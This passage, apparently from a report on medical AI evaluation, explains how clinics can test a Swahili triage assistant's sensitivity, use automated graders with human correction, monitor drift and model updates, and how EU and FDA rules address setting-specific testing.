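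An automated judge would be much cheaper than the clinicians but less reliable. Patel and colleagues, in their paper on static leaderboards, cite an industrial benchmark on which experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The automated judge reached only 0.61 on the same 30 scenarios.

### Freezing the system, running the test and reporting it

Before the test, the clinics and the developer record the exact model version, prompt, alert threshold and other settings, and agree not to change them. The result applies only to that configuration. Carnimeo and colleagues note that performance can vary between versions of the same tuberculosis software. For IDx-DR, an independent company locked the system and denied the developer access to it and to the results until the data were final.

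Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect test results. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested an automated judge whose prompt included a few examples of accepted and rejected answers. The answers being judged stayed the same, and only the balance of the examples changed. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers, which raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal imbalance towards rejections had no comparable effect. If the clinics use an automated grader for any part of the test, they need to freeze its prompt too.

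They then run the test once. If the developer adjusts the assistant after a failure and tries again on new messages, an assistant that stays at 85% sensitivity has a 5% chance of passing each time. Over three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 14% (1 − 0.95³). Reusing the same messages would make the test even less reliable, because the developer could have adjusted the assistant to fit them.

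The report gives the four counts used to calculate sensitivity and specificity, the intervals, the results for each group, the number of messages the assistant couldn't process, and every departure from the plan. It also accounts for missing labels. In the IDx-DR trial, 40 people had no completed expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues checked the worst case by assuming the system was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, still above the 75% threshold in their statistical test. The clinics then apply the rule they wrote at the start.

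### Finding more urgent messages with fewer labels

Labelling 5,660 messages three times each is expensive, and 95% of them aren't urgent. Sampling more heavily where urgent messages are likely can save work. Suppose a keyword search and a second model sort 10,000 messages into 2,000 that are possibly urgent and 8,000 that probably aren't. The clinicians label half of the possibly urgent messages and a tenth of the rest.

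| | Messages | Labelled | Urgent messages found | Caught by the assistant | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly urgent | 2,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 220 | 2 |
| Probably not urgent | 8,000 | 800 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Each urgent message counts for as many messages as it represents, so the estimated sensitivity is

(2 × 220 + 10 × 1) / (2 × 240 + 10 × 2) = 450 / 500 = 90%.

The margin of error is about 5 points. This test used 1,800 labels, and a random sample would need roughly 2,900 for the same precision. The saving is smaller than one might expect from finding 242 urgent messages, because more than half of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two urgent messages in the unlikely group. If the assistant had missed both, the estimate would have been 88%.

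Skipping the unlikely group altogether can inflate the assistant's measured sensitivity. If the assistant's own flags do the sorting and clinicians label only flagged messages, every urgent message they find is one the assistant flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate a milder form with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 are found to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 are found to have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling both groups up to their full size gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones,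 so the scan's true sensitivity is closer to 57%.

This correction uses the same weighting as the triage table, and its result is unstable when few missed cases turn up. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one. The clinics should therefore plan to label enough unflagged messages to find a reasonable number of misses.

Selective labelling can also make specificity look too low. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* estimated that tuberculosis software had a specificity of at least 83.6% among everyone eligible for mass screening. Three earlier studies of the same product reported figures from under 50% to 62% because they counted only people with laboratory results, all of whom had symptoms or abnormal X-rays. They left out the many healthy people the software had correctly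 classified as negative.

The Manila project avoided most of the labelling work in another way. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* sets out a full local study with laboratory confirmation, which Carnimeo and colleagues consider impractical for some programmes. They instead chose a threshold at which the software would refer about as many people as the radiologists had, 224 out of 641. This keeps the laboratory's workload stable, but the software and the radiologists could refer equal numbers and still choose different people. The project also did laboratory tests only on people with high scores or symptoms, so the 633 cases it found don't show how many the software missed.

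Seeking out particular kinds of patient carries a different risk, which is that sensitivity will look too high if their disease is easier to detect. Partway through the IDx-DR trial, the researchers began to recruit people with poorly controlled blood sugar, as their plan allowed, and 101 of the 198 patients with eye disease came from this group. Their disease may have been more advanced and so easier to see. The researchers corrected specificity, but not sensitivity, for this recruitment, though they found no significant link between sensitivity and blood sugar. The triage clinics would face a similar problem if they took urgent messages from ambulance records, because somebody had already recognised those messages as urgent.

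### Correcting automated labels with human ones

Suppose the developer later wants to know what share of the assistant's Swahili replies are acceptable. With prediction-powered inference, an automated grader marks thousands of replies, and a small set of human marks corrects its average. In Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, the general formula is

estimate = λ × (average of g over U replies) + (average of h − λg over L replies).

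Here g is the grader's mark and h is the human's. The grader alone marks U replies, and both the grader and people mark another L. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the grader. When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human marks.

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of 5,000 replies. On another 200, it accepts 88% while nurses accept 80%, so it is too lenient by 8 percentage points. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 90% − 8% = 82%. If the 200 replies are a random sample from the same source, the grader's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest. The corrected estimate is therefore unbiased even if the grader is biased, for any λ fixed in advance.

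It saves more labels when the grader's marks follow the human marks more closely from case to case. Gao and colleagues show that with many unlabelled cases and the best λ, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the grader's marks and the human marks. A correlation of 0.8 would save about 64%. The Swahili grader in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.33 with the nurse, so it would save about 11%.

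Strong models can also save few human labels on some tasks. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. If each answer won about half the time, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.37, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 13%.

The correction fails if the labelled replies differ from the rest, as might happen if nurses mark only the short replies or the grader's prompt changes between the two batches. A single correction can also be right on average but wrong for a group. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that uneven judge performance can bias an evaluation. If the grader is more lenient with replies to older patients, the result for those patients needs its own human marks. With few human marks, the usual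 intervals can be unreliable, and choosing λ from the same marks can introduce some bias.

A simpler method gives most of the benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted cases into ten bins by automatic score, had people label the same proportion of each bin, and averaged the human labels, weighting each bin by its size. Adding the best prediction-powered correction they tried reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

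Liu and colleagues also tried using early labels to decide which bins needed more labels. This improved the estimates for 17 of 19 systems on one dataset, but the 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A clinic that used those intervals for a pass or fail decision would take more risk than it planned. Proportional sampling within bins is safer unless a statistician designs the test.

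### When nobody knows the distribution of conversations

All these calculations assume that test messages and future messages are sampled from the same source. Mukundan and colleagues object that for open-ended conversation with a language model, nobody has good evidence of what that source is. Defining a probability for every possible conversation doesn't make future conversations follow it. What a person types next depends on the model's last answer, the screen layout and the person's reasons for asking. Without a justified assumption linking test conversations to later ones, an average score doesn't guarantee similar performance in the intended use, however many cases it covers.

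The objection applies strongly to an assistant that questions patients. If a new version asks about fever before pain, patients will give different answers, so stored conversations with the old version, however many there are, no longer represent the answers the new version will receive.

The clinics can avoid much of the problem by narrowing the use. If the assistant only flags a patient's opening message, nothing it does in that conversation can have influenced the text it reads. Mukundan and colleagues accept that such a bounded workflow may allow a defensible model of the inputs. The assistant can still have some influence across conversations, because patients may learn that certain words get a faster reply.

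Sampling real traffic also makes the claim more modest and easier to defend. If the clinics draw messages at random from all those that arrived in March, the formulas give a valid estimate for March's messages without a theory of how patients write. For an assistant that holds conversations, the sample must be whole conversations with the version the clinics plan to use, which they can collect from volunteers or in a supervised pilot.

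Generalizing from March to later months requires an assumption, which the clinics should write down in a form that can be checked. They might assume that for the next six months the mix of symptoms, the share of dictated messages and the regional varieties of Swahili will stay close to March's. A cholera outbreak or a new messaging app would break that assumption.

For a general health chatbot, even this may be more than anyone can justify. Testers can still try it on a set of scenarios and make a narrower claim. Mukundan and colleagues describe a study by Draelos and others in which doctors judged 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 medical questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Mukundan and colleagues say this doesn't estimate how often patients get unsafe advice in ordinary use, because the questions aren't a sample of what patients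 ask. The result is still a good reason not to let those chatbots advise patients unsupervised, since finding a danger doesn't require knowing exactly how common it is. The lack of a representative sample is a much bigger problem for a claim that a chatbot has passed, because showing that it is safe enough does require knowing how often it gives unsafe advice.

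## Deciding on the result and testing again

Suppose the assistant catches 220 of the 283 urgent messages in its qualification test, or 78%. The 95% interval runs from about 73% to 82%, so it has clearly failed to reach the 85% minimum. If it catches 245, it falls short of the pass mark of 251, but the interval runs from 82% to 90%, so the true sensitivity could be above or below the minimum. In that case, the clinics can test a new batch of messages if the protocol allowed a second attempt. If they accept a 2.5% risk of a wrong pass in each of two attempts, the total risk stays just under 5%, but each attempt needs a higher pass mark.

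After any result, the clinics have several options.

| Choice | When it makes sense | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant as tested | It passes overall and in every group | Nothing at first, then regular samples |
| Use it for some groups or languages only | One group fails, and staff can identify its messages | Whether the sorting works and excluded patients still get prompt care |
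| Change the alarm threshold | It ranks messages well but flags too many or too few | Sensitivity and specificity in every group, on new messages |
| Adapt it with local data | The failures share a cause that more examples could fix | Everything, on messages not used for adapting it |
| Translate messages into English first | It does much better on good English translations of the same messages | The whole chain, including the translation |
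| Send uncertain cases to people | Its mistakes are mostly in cases where it is unsure | Errors in the cases it handles alone, and staff workload |
| Do not use it | It fails for no clear reason, or nurses do better without it | Nothing until a new version arrives |

### Moving the alarm threshold

Suppose the assistant gives each message an urgency score from 0 to 100 and flags those at or above a threshold. These invented figures are for 1,000 clinic messages, 50 of them urgent.

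| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent messages missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 80% | 2 | 190 | 20% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 70 | 80% | 96% | 10 | 38 | 51% |
| 85 | 60% | 98% | 20 | 19 | 61% |

Raising the threshold from 30 to 50 removes 95 false alarms but misses three more urgent messages, or about 32 fewer false alarms per extra miss. Going from 50 to 70 removes only 11 per extra miss, and going from 70 to 85 removes two. If the clinics would tolerate up to 20 false alarms to avoid missing one urgent message, they should choose 50. A threshold of 30 would also produce 238 flags, more than the 190 the nurses can handle, and at 70 the sensitivity is below the 85% minimum.

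In breast screening, the choice of threshold can greatly change how many women a tool recalls. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a tool that, at its preset threshold, would have recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, while the screening service recalled 5.0%. Recalibrating the threshold reduced the tool's recall rate to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled that rate, so each software version needed its own threshold. With those thresholds, the tool would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers were found at screening.

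In a later evaluation among 10,889 women in Scotland, a newer version of the tool increased cancer detection by more than 10% (University of Glasgow, *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*) and reduced workload by more than 30% (O'Shea, 2026, *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload*). Part of that evaluation used simulated workflows, and the tool itself had changed, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new threshold. But a hospital that had rejected the tool for its 48% recall rate would have blamed the model for a problem caused by its threshold setting.

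A clinic that picks the threshold with the best test results will usually overestimate how well that threshold works, because some of its apparent advantage is luck. The clinic therefore has to check the threshold on messages it didn't use to make the choice.

### Other responses to a failure

Restricting use makes sense when the failure is confined to one group. In the earlier breakdown by age, the assistant caught only 53% of urgent messages that older patients had dictated. Nurses could promptly read every message dictated by an older patient and rely on the assistant for the rest, where it caught 879 of 960 urgent messages (92%). This works only if the system reliably identifies the messages to exclude and nurses have time to read them. Otherwise, the restriction raises the assistant's score without helping older patients.

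Adapting the model can fix a wider range of failures. *Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection* reports that updating a model for infections after surgery with local data significantly improved its ability to rank patients by risk at two academic hospitals. In *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (2025), a brain bleeding detector reached acceptable accuracy after two rounds of retraining and more than three months of clinical evaluation. The last version learned from 40 local scans on which people had outlined the bleeding, including some that earlier versions had missed. Its scores rose considerably on held-out local cases, but the researchers considered a dataset closer to clinical practice to be a more realistic test.

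Local text also needs checking before anyone trains on it. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined four public collections of English sentences paired with supposed Luxembourgish translations. The share of these translations that were in another language ranged from under 1% to 99% across the collections. The paper also found that models produced better Luxembourgish when the instructions in the worked examples were in English, French or German. A developer short of Swahili examples may therefore get better results by combining a small, carefully checked set with English material than by using Swahili alone.

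Translating everything into English is cheaper than retraining, but the evidence that it helps is weak. *Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) asked eight models 50 questions in Kazakh and Mongolian, either directly or with instructions to translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. Translation raised the average score of two models with a lot of Chinese training data by 2.2 points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. Five models trained mainly on English scored about one point lower with translation. Chance could explain differences this small. Strong models mostly reason in English anyway, so an explicit translation step may add little benefit and may introduce errors.

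The clinics can also let the assistant decide clear cases and send the rest to people. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) tests a system with three tiers of cases: those accepted after one run of the model, those accepted when five runs are consistent, and those left to a clinician. To check whether each tier is accurate enough, it uses the lower end of a Wilson interval calculated from local test cases. The paper warns against transferring thresholds between hospitals, and its cost figures leave out the clinicians' time, which is often the largest expense. For the triage assistant, sending a nurse the messages just below the threshold has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Running the assistant several times on each message and sending a nurse those with inconsistent answers could find mistakes that a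 lower threshold would miss.

If none of these options works, the clinics should carry on without the assistant. They would lose any benefit it might have brought, so the labelled messages are worth keeping to test the next version or a rival product.

### Why a pass expires

A passing result applies to one version of a system in one period. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and methods of recording data change.

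The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called CAN to identify patients likely to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated its scores for more than five million veterans a year, using the original formula throughout. The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which added an estimated 18,288 false positives, roughly 4% of the total. The researchers found no significant decline before the pandemic.

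Most of this decline came from prevalence shift. The share of veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the algorithm continued to flag the top tenth of patients. If its sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the positive predictive value would still have dropped to about 15%. Retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had changed most did not reduce the decline, which fits this explanation, and flagging fewer patients would have helped more.

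Other systems have become worse at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation, which left the models and thresholds unchanged. In the table, a calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, while a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

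| System | AUC before use | AUC after six months | Slope before use | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the ward system's first six months, the AUC fell only to 0.81, but the calibration slope had already fallen to 0.88. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late. Worse calibration was more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patient population. An association in four systems doesn't prove the cause, but missing and delayed inputs are easy to count.

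A model's performance doesn't always decline when the patient population changes. For a year during the pandemic, *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool for deciding when to order blood cultures. The tool's AUC was 0.78, within the range of its original tests, even though 328 of the patients had COVID-19 and the training data contained none.

A system can also alter the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. Suppose the assistant flags a patient with early sepsis, and prompt treatment prevents the patient from getting worse. If the clinics label messages by what happened afterwards, this correct flag counts as a false alarm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* points out that when a model gets worse at ranking patients by risk, this can therefore be a sign of benefit. A model can also stay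 accurate while causing harm. If doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, more of them will die and the model will look accurate.

Retraining on such data can make a model worse. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. The clinics should record which messages the assistant flagged and what nurses did in response, and label urgency from the message as well as the outcome.

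### When the provider updates the model

A newer model usually has a higher average score, but it can still fail on cases the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these negative flips. They studied five updates to small open models. On one set of programming tasks, each old version solved between 121 and 296 problems, and its update failed on 17 to 40 of those. They looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would identify negative flips without labels, but none worked best for every task and update.

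An update can also make a prompt tuned for the old version work less well. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query. With one prompt, GPT-4o Mini gave the same grade as people 55.8% of the time, but GPT-5 Mini did so only 35.6% of the time. With a different grading method, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%, so the newer model was not worse at grading in every case.

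A model may change without an announcement. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by one model passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next, although the model name was the same. A single failure could be random variation, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, but it is a reason to repeat tests even when the version appears unchanged. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* recommends freezing the model version and re-evaluating before each upgrade.

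*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and a fresh set. The fixed set gives a simple measure of change, the share of cases in which the two versions choose different outcomes. Suppose the old assistant caught 255 of the 283 urgent test messages and the new one catches 258. The total has barely changed, but the new version might catch 12 messages that the old one missed and miss nine that the old one caught. Clinicians can read those nine in a few minutes and may find that they all describe complications of pregnancy. The fresh set is necessary because the fixed messages gradually go out of date, and a developer who has seen them may have tuned the assistant to them.

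### Drift alarms and labelled samples

A drift alarm compares recent inputs with earlier ones and needs no labels. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into categories and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If dictated messages rise from 20% to 40% of all messages, the index is 0.2 × ln(2) − 0.2 × ln(0.75) = 0.20. By convention, values from 0.1 to 0.25 indicate a moderate change, and higher values indicate a large one.

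Small clinics will have trouble with such alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that the index gives frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 cases. More cautious tests can miss real changes when there are few cases. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) raised the share of men among chest X-ray patients. Their test detected an increase of 40% with 4,000 images but detected nothing with 500. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

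An alarm also doesn't show whether the model's performance has dropped. When COVID-19 arrived at the hospitals that Kore and colleagues studied, the X-rays changed detectably, but the model's average AUC stayed about the same. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses emergency triage records to predict which patients will need a hospital bed (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). Patients' recorded complaints differed greatly from the training data in almost every quarter for six years. The model ranked patients slightly better than it had in training, with an average AUC of 0.875, but the error in its predicted number of beds rose from almost zero to 7.4 a day.

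In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally that some detectable changes can't affect a model's performance. They altered the internal features of X-ray models in six ways that left every output the same. An alarm based on those features went off all six times, and one based on outputs never did. Failing to detect a harmful change is more dangerous than a false alarm, because a concept shift like the one with the fever messages can leave the inputs and the flags unchanged while the assistant misses more of the urgent cases.

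The clinics therefore also need to label a random sample of messages regularly, including unflagged ones. Suppose they label 400 a month, of which 20 are urgent, and treat five or more misses among those 20 as an alarm to investigate. If the assistant's sensitivity is still 90%, there will be a false alarm in 4% of months. If sensitivity has dropped to 70%, there will be an alarm in 76% of months. A drop to 80% causes an alarm in only 37% of months, but the chance of at least one within three months is 75%. Even with no decline, there is a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so the clinics should respond to an alarm by labelling a larger sample before anyone switches the assistant off.

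### Recurring local validation

In 2023, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues proposed in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* that the main test of a medical model should take place where it will be used. They argue that researchers often choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. A model that relies on how a hospital delivers care shouldn't be expected to work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They recommend testing at each site before use, either on past records or on current patients without showing clinicians the output, then adapting the model if necessary and repeating the test over time.

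Their paper makes an argument but presents no new data. It is persuasive about the final decision at each site, but less persuasive about abandoning outside tests. A clinic can't test every product on the market locally, so results from several other hospitals help it choose which ones to try.

Later projects have put the steps into practice. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a shared, open-source system installed at six Canadian institutions. A heart-imaging model first ran silently, then had its results shown to clinicians, and then was used under monitoring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. When it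 ran on 9,266 live cases without affecting care, the researchers found a shift that required a new threshold, a problem that the large study of past cases had not resolved. Neither project measured whether patients do better at hospitals that keep testing.

Tests don't need to be repeated very often. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, retraining reduced the bed error from 7.4 a day to between 4.0 and 4.5, and retraining every six months worked as well as every three. That result comes from one Australian hospital. A sudden outbreak or software update would still require an immediate check.

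### Who can afford to keep testing

The main objection is that small clinics and small language communities don't have the staff for this much testing. If a label takes one minute and three clinicians label each message, the monthly sample of 400 messages takes 20 hours of clinicians' time, or 240 hours a year. The first test of 5,660 messages takes 283 hours. A language with few speakers may have only a handful of clinicians who can label the messages.

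Cost seems to be an obstacle to retesting. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) notes that community hospitals lack the money and equipment of academic centres and have few practical tools for checking a model after installation. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. That figure covers makers' plans and doesn't show that cost was why so few had one.

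One reply is to share test sets. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes using PERFORMS, a collection of screening cases, to check each software update without a new clinical trial. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* does something similar for language models in a smaller language, and found that models with the same name performed differently from one release to the next. A shared Swahili set could detect a bad update for every clinic at once. But a testing body would have to keep the messages private, and the set would not reveal a problem with one clinic's microphones.

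Clinics can also share the staff and software for testing. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* lists programmes run by the American College of Radiology, including AI-LAB for evaluating models on a hospital's own data and Assess-AI for monitoring them in use. If ten triage clinics pooled their monthly sample, each would contribute two hours of labelling. But with two urgent messages per clinic each month, a failure at a single clinic could go unnoticed for a long time. Each clinic would still need to count its own missing inputs and to record complaints and missed emergencies.

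The third reply is to match the amount of testing to the risk, as *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends. If nurses read every message within an hour and the assistant only changes the order, a missed flag makes a patient wait at most an extra hour, and a small sample every few months may be enough. If unflagged messages wait until the next day, the clinics need the monthly sample. If nobody reads unflagged messages, the clinics need much more testing than that.

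Good evidence on the total cost is scarce, and the figures here for the triage clinics are only illustrative. The objection is right that a small clinic can't be expected to do all the testing alone. But an untested assistant harms the patients whose urgent messages it misses. A clinic that can't afford even a shared test can still use the assistant to sort the queue while nurses read every message as promptly as before.

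## What approval rules require and what they leave out

Small clinics could do less testing themselves if regulators made developers test each product for the settings where they sell it. Regulators already approve medical devices and automated cars only for stated conditions, and the European Union (EU) and the United States are extending this approach to AI. But as of late 2026, most rules on testing in the setting of use are voluntary, in draft or not yet in effect.

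### Approval for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, which specifies the task, the patients and sometimes the equipment. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes who hadn't already been diagnosed with the eye disease, using photographs from one model of camera. The authorisation doesn't cover a clinic that uses a different camera, however well the system did in its trial. For tools that support drug development, the agency calls the equivalent description a context of use.

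Once the FDA has authorised the first product of a new kind, it can set conditions for similar ones. On 30 November 2026, for example, it added a category to its regulations for software that analyses images from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a tiny camera. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the conditions address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

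Engineers of automated cars call the permitted driving conditions an operational design domain, which covers factors such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. UN Regulation 157, the first international regulation for automated lane keeping, took effect in 2021. It limited these systems to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The car must detect when it is about to leave these conditions and prompt the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must stop. Governments later raised the limit to 130 km/h, but a manufacturer still has to show that its system is safe at the higher speed.

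This approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Their developers sell them for almost any task, so nobody can list all the conditions of use in advance. A car can measure its speed and detect rain, but an assistant has no equally reliable way to detect that a patient's wording or illness is unlike anything in its tests, and it will usually answer anyway.

Regulators can still approve a product built on such a model for a narrow use, like flagging adults' opening messages in Swahili, but they have little experience doing so. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

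### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets its most detailed testing duties for high-risk systems, including many medical products and systems that triage emergency patients. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 10*, the data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose, including for the groups of people concerned. Article 10(4) adds that the data must take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the purpose requires. If the triage developer advertised its assistant for Swahili messages from malarial areas, it would have trouble defending a test that used only English ones.

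The developer's duties depend heavily on how it describes the product. Article 3 of the Act defines the intended purpose by the context and conditions of use that the provider gives in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A developer could therefore avoid having to collect Swahili data by saying that the assistant is for English messages only. This statement would at least warn the clinics, and the developer couldn't then promote the product for Swahili without taking on more duties.

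Article 10(4) covers a system's data, not its results. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system is presumed to comply if it was trained and tested on data that reflect its setting. An assistant that caught only 60% of urgent Swahili messages could still be presumed to comply.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must state in its instructions the level and the measures used. The article sets no minimum and doesn't say which measure to use. A provider could report overall accuracy, which can hide a high rate of missed cases, as it would for the first Epic sepsis model. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

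These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety law, such as medical devices. It left the wording of Articles 10(4) and 15 unchanged. The Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

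Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A provider that sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A triage assistant that is updated often might lose the exemption quickly if an update counts as a significant change.

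Providers also lack detailed guidance. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and that advice on meeting the duties will come later.

The July regulation makes testing by group easier. Providers and users of AI systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias. The provision permits these checks on a wider range of systems but does not require anyone to run them.

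### FDA guidance

The FDA's main advice on AI devices is a 67-page draft from January 2025, which Al-Faruque (2025) describes in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft encourages makers to test performance across representative populations and to monitor devices for drift after release. Finalising it was a second-tier priority in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for the year that began in October 2026. Even the final version will be a recommendation, not a binding rule. The FDA also judges devices for use in the United States, so clinics in East Africa can learn little from its authorisation about how a device will perform on their own patients.

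The FDA has already finalized its guidance on planned model changes. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the first final version to 4 December 2024, and the FDA issued another in August 2025. A device maker can submit a plan that describes future changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

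Suppose the triage developer planned to retrain its assistant on messages from new clinics, and to release each update only if tests showed that sensitivity exceeded 85% at every clinic. This plan would set the pass mark in advance, as a qualification test does. The plan could not cover a new intended use, such as giving patients advice.

The FDA has so far only sought feedback on how to assess generative AI devices before and after release, through a discussion paper published in August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, one idea in the paper is a "competency assessment" modelled on physicians' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Clinical confirmation is essential because exam scores in the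 Oxford study were a poor guide to how well people did with a model's help.

The paper also raises the possibility of a shared file about a general model that makers of different devices could cite. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each maker would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective. Makers would duplicate less paperwork, but the general model's benchmark scores would not be treated as proof that every product built on it works.

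The proposals drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports basing risk assessment on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It also warns that poorly judged rules could delay useful products. The two risk factors can help regulators decide how much evidence a device needs, but regulators would still have to decide which patients and languages the evidence must cover.

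| Measure | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Data that suit the setting, and appropriate accuracy | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Representative testing and monitoring | Draft since January 2025 |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Updates without a new application | Final, but not binding |
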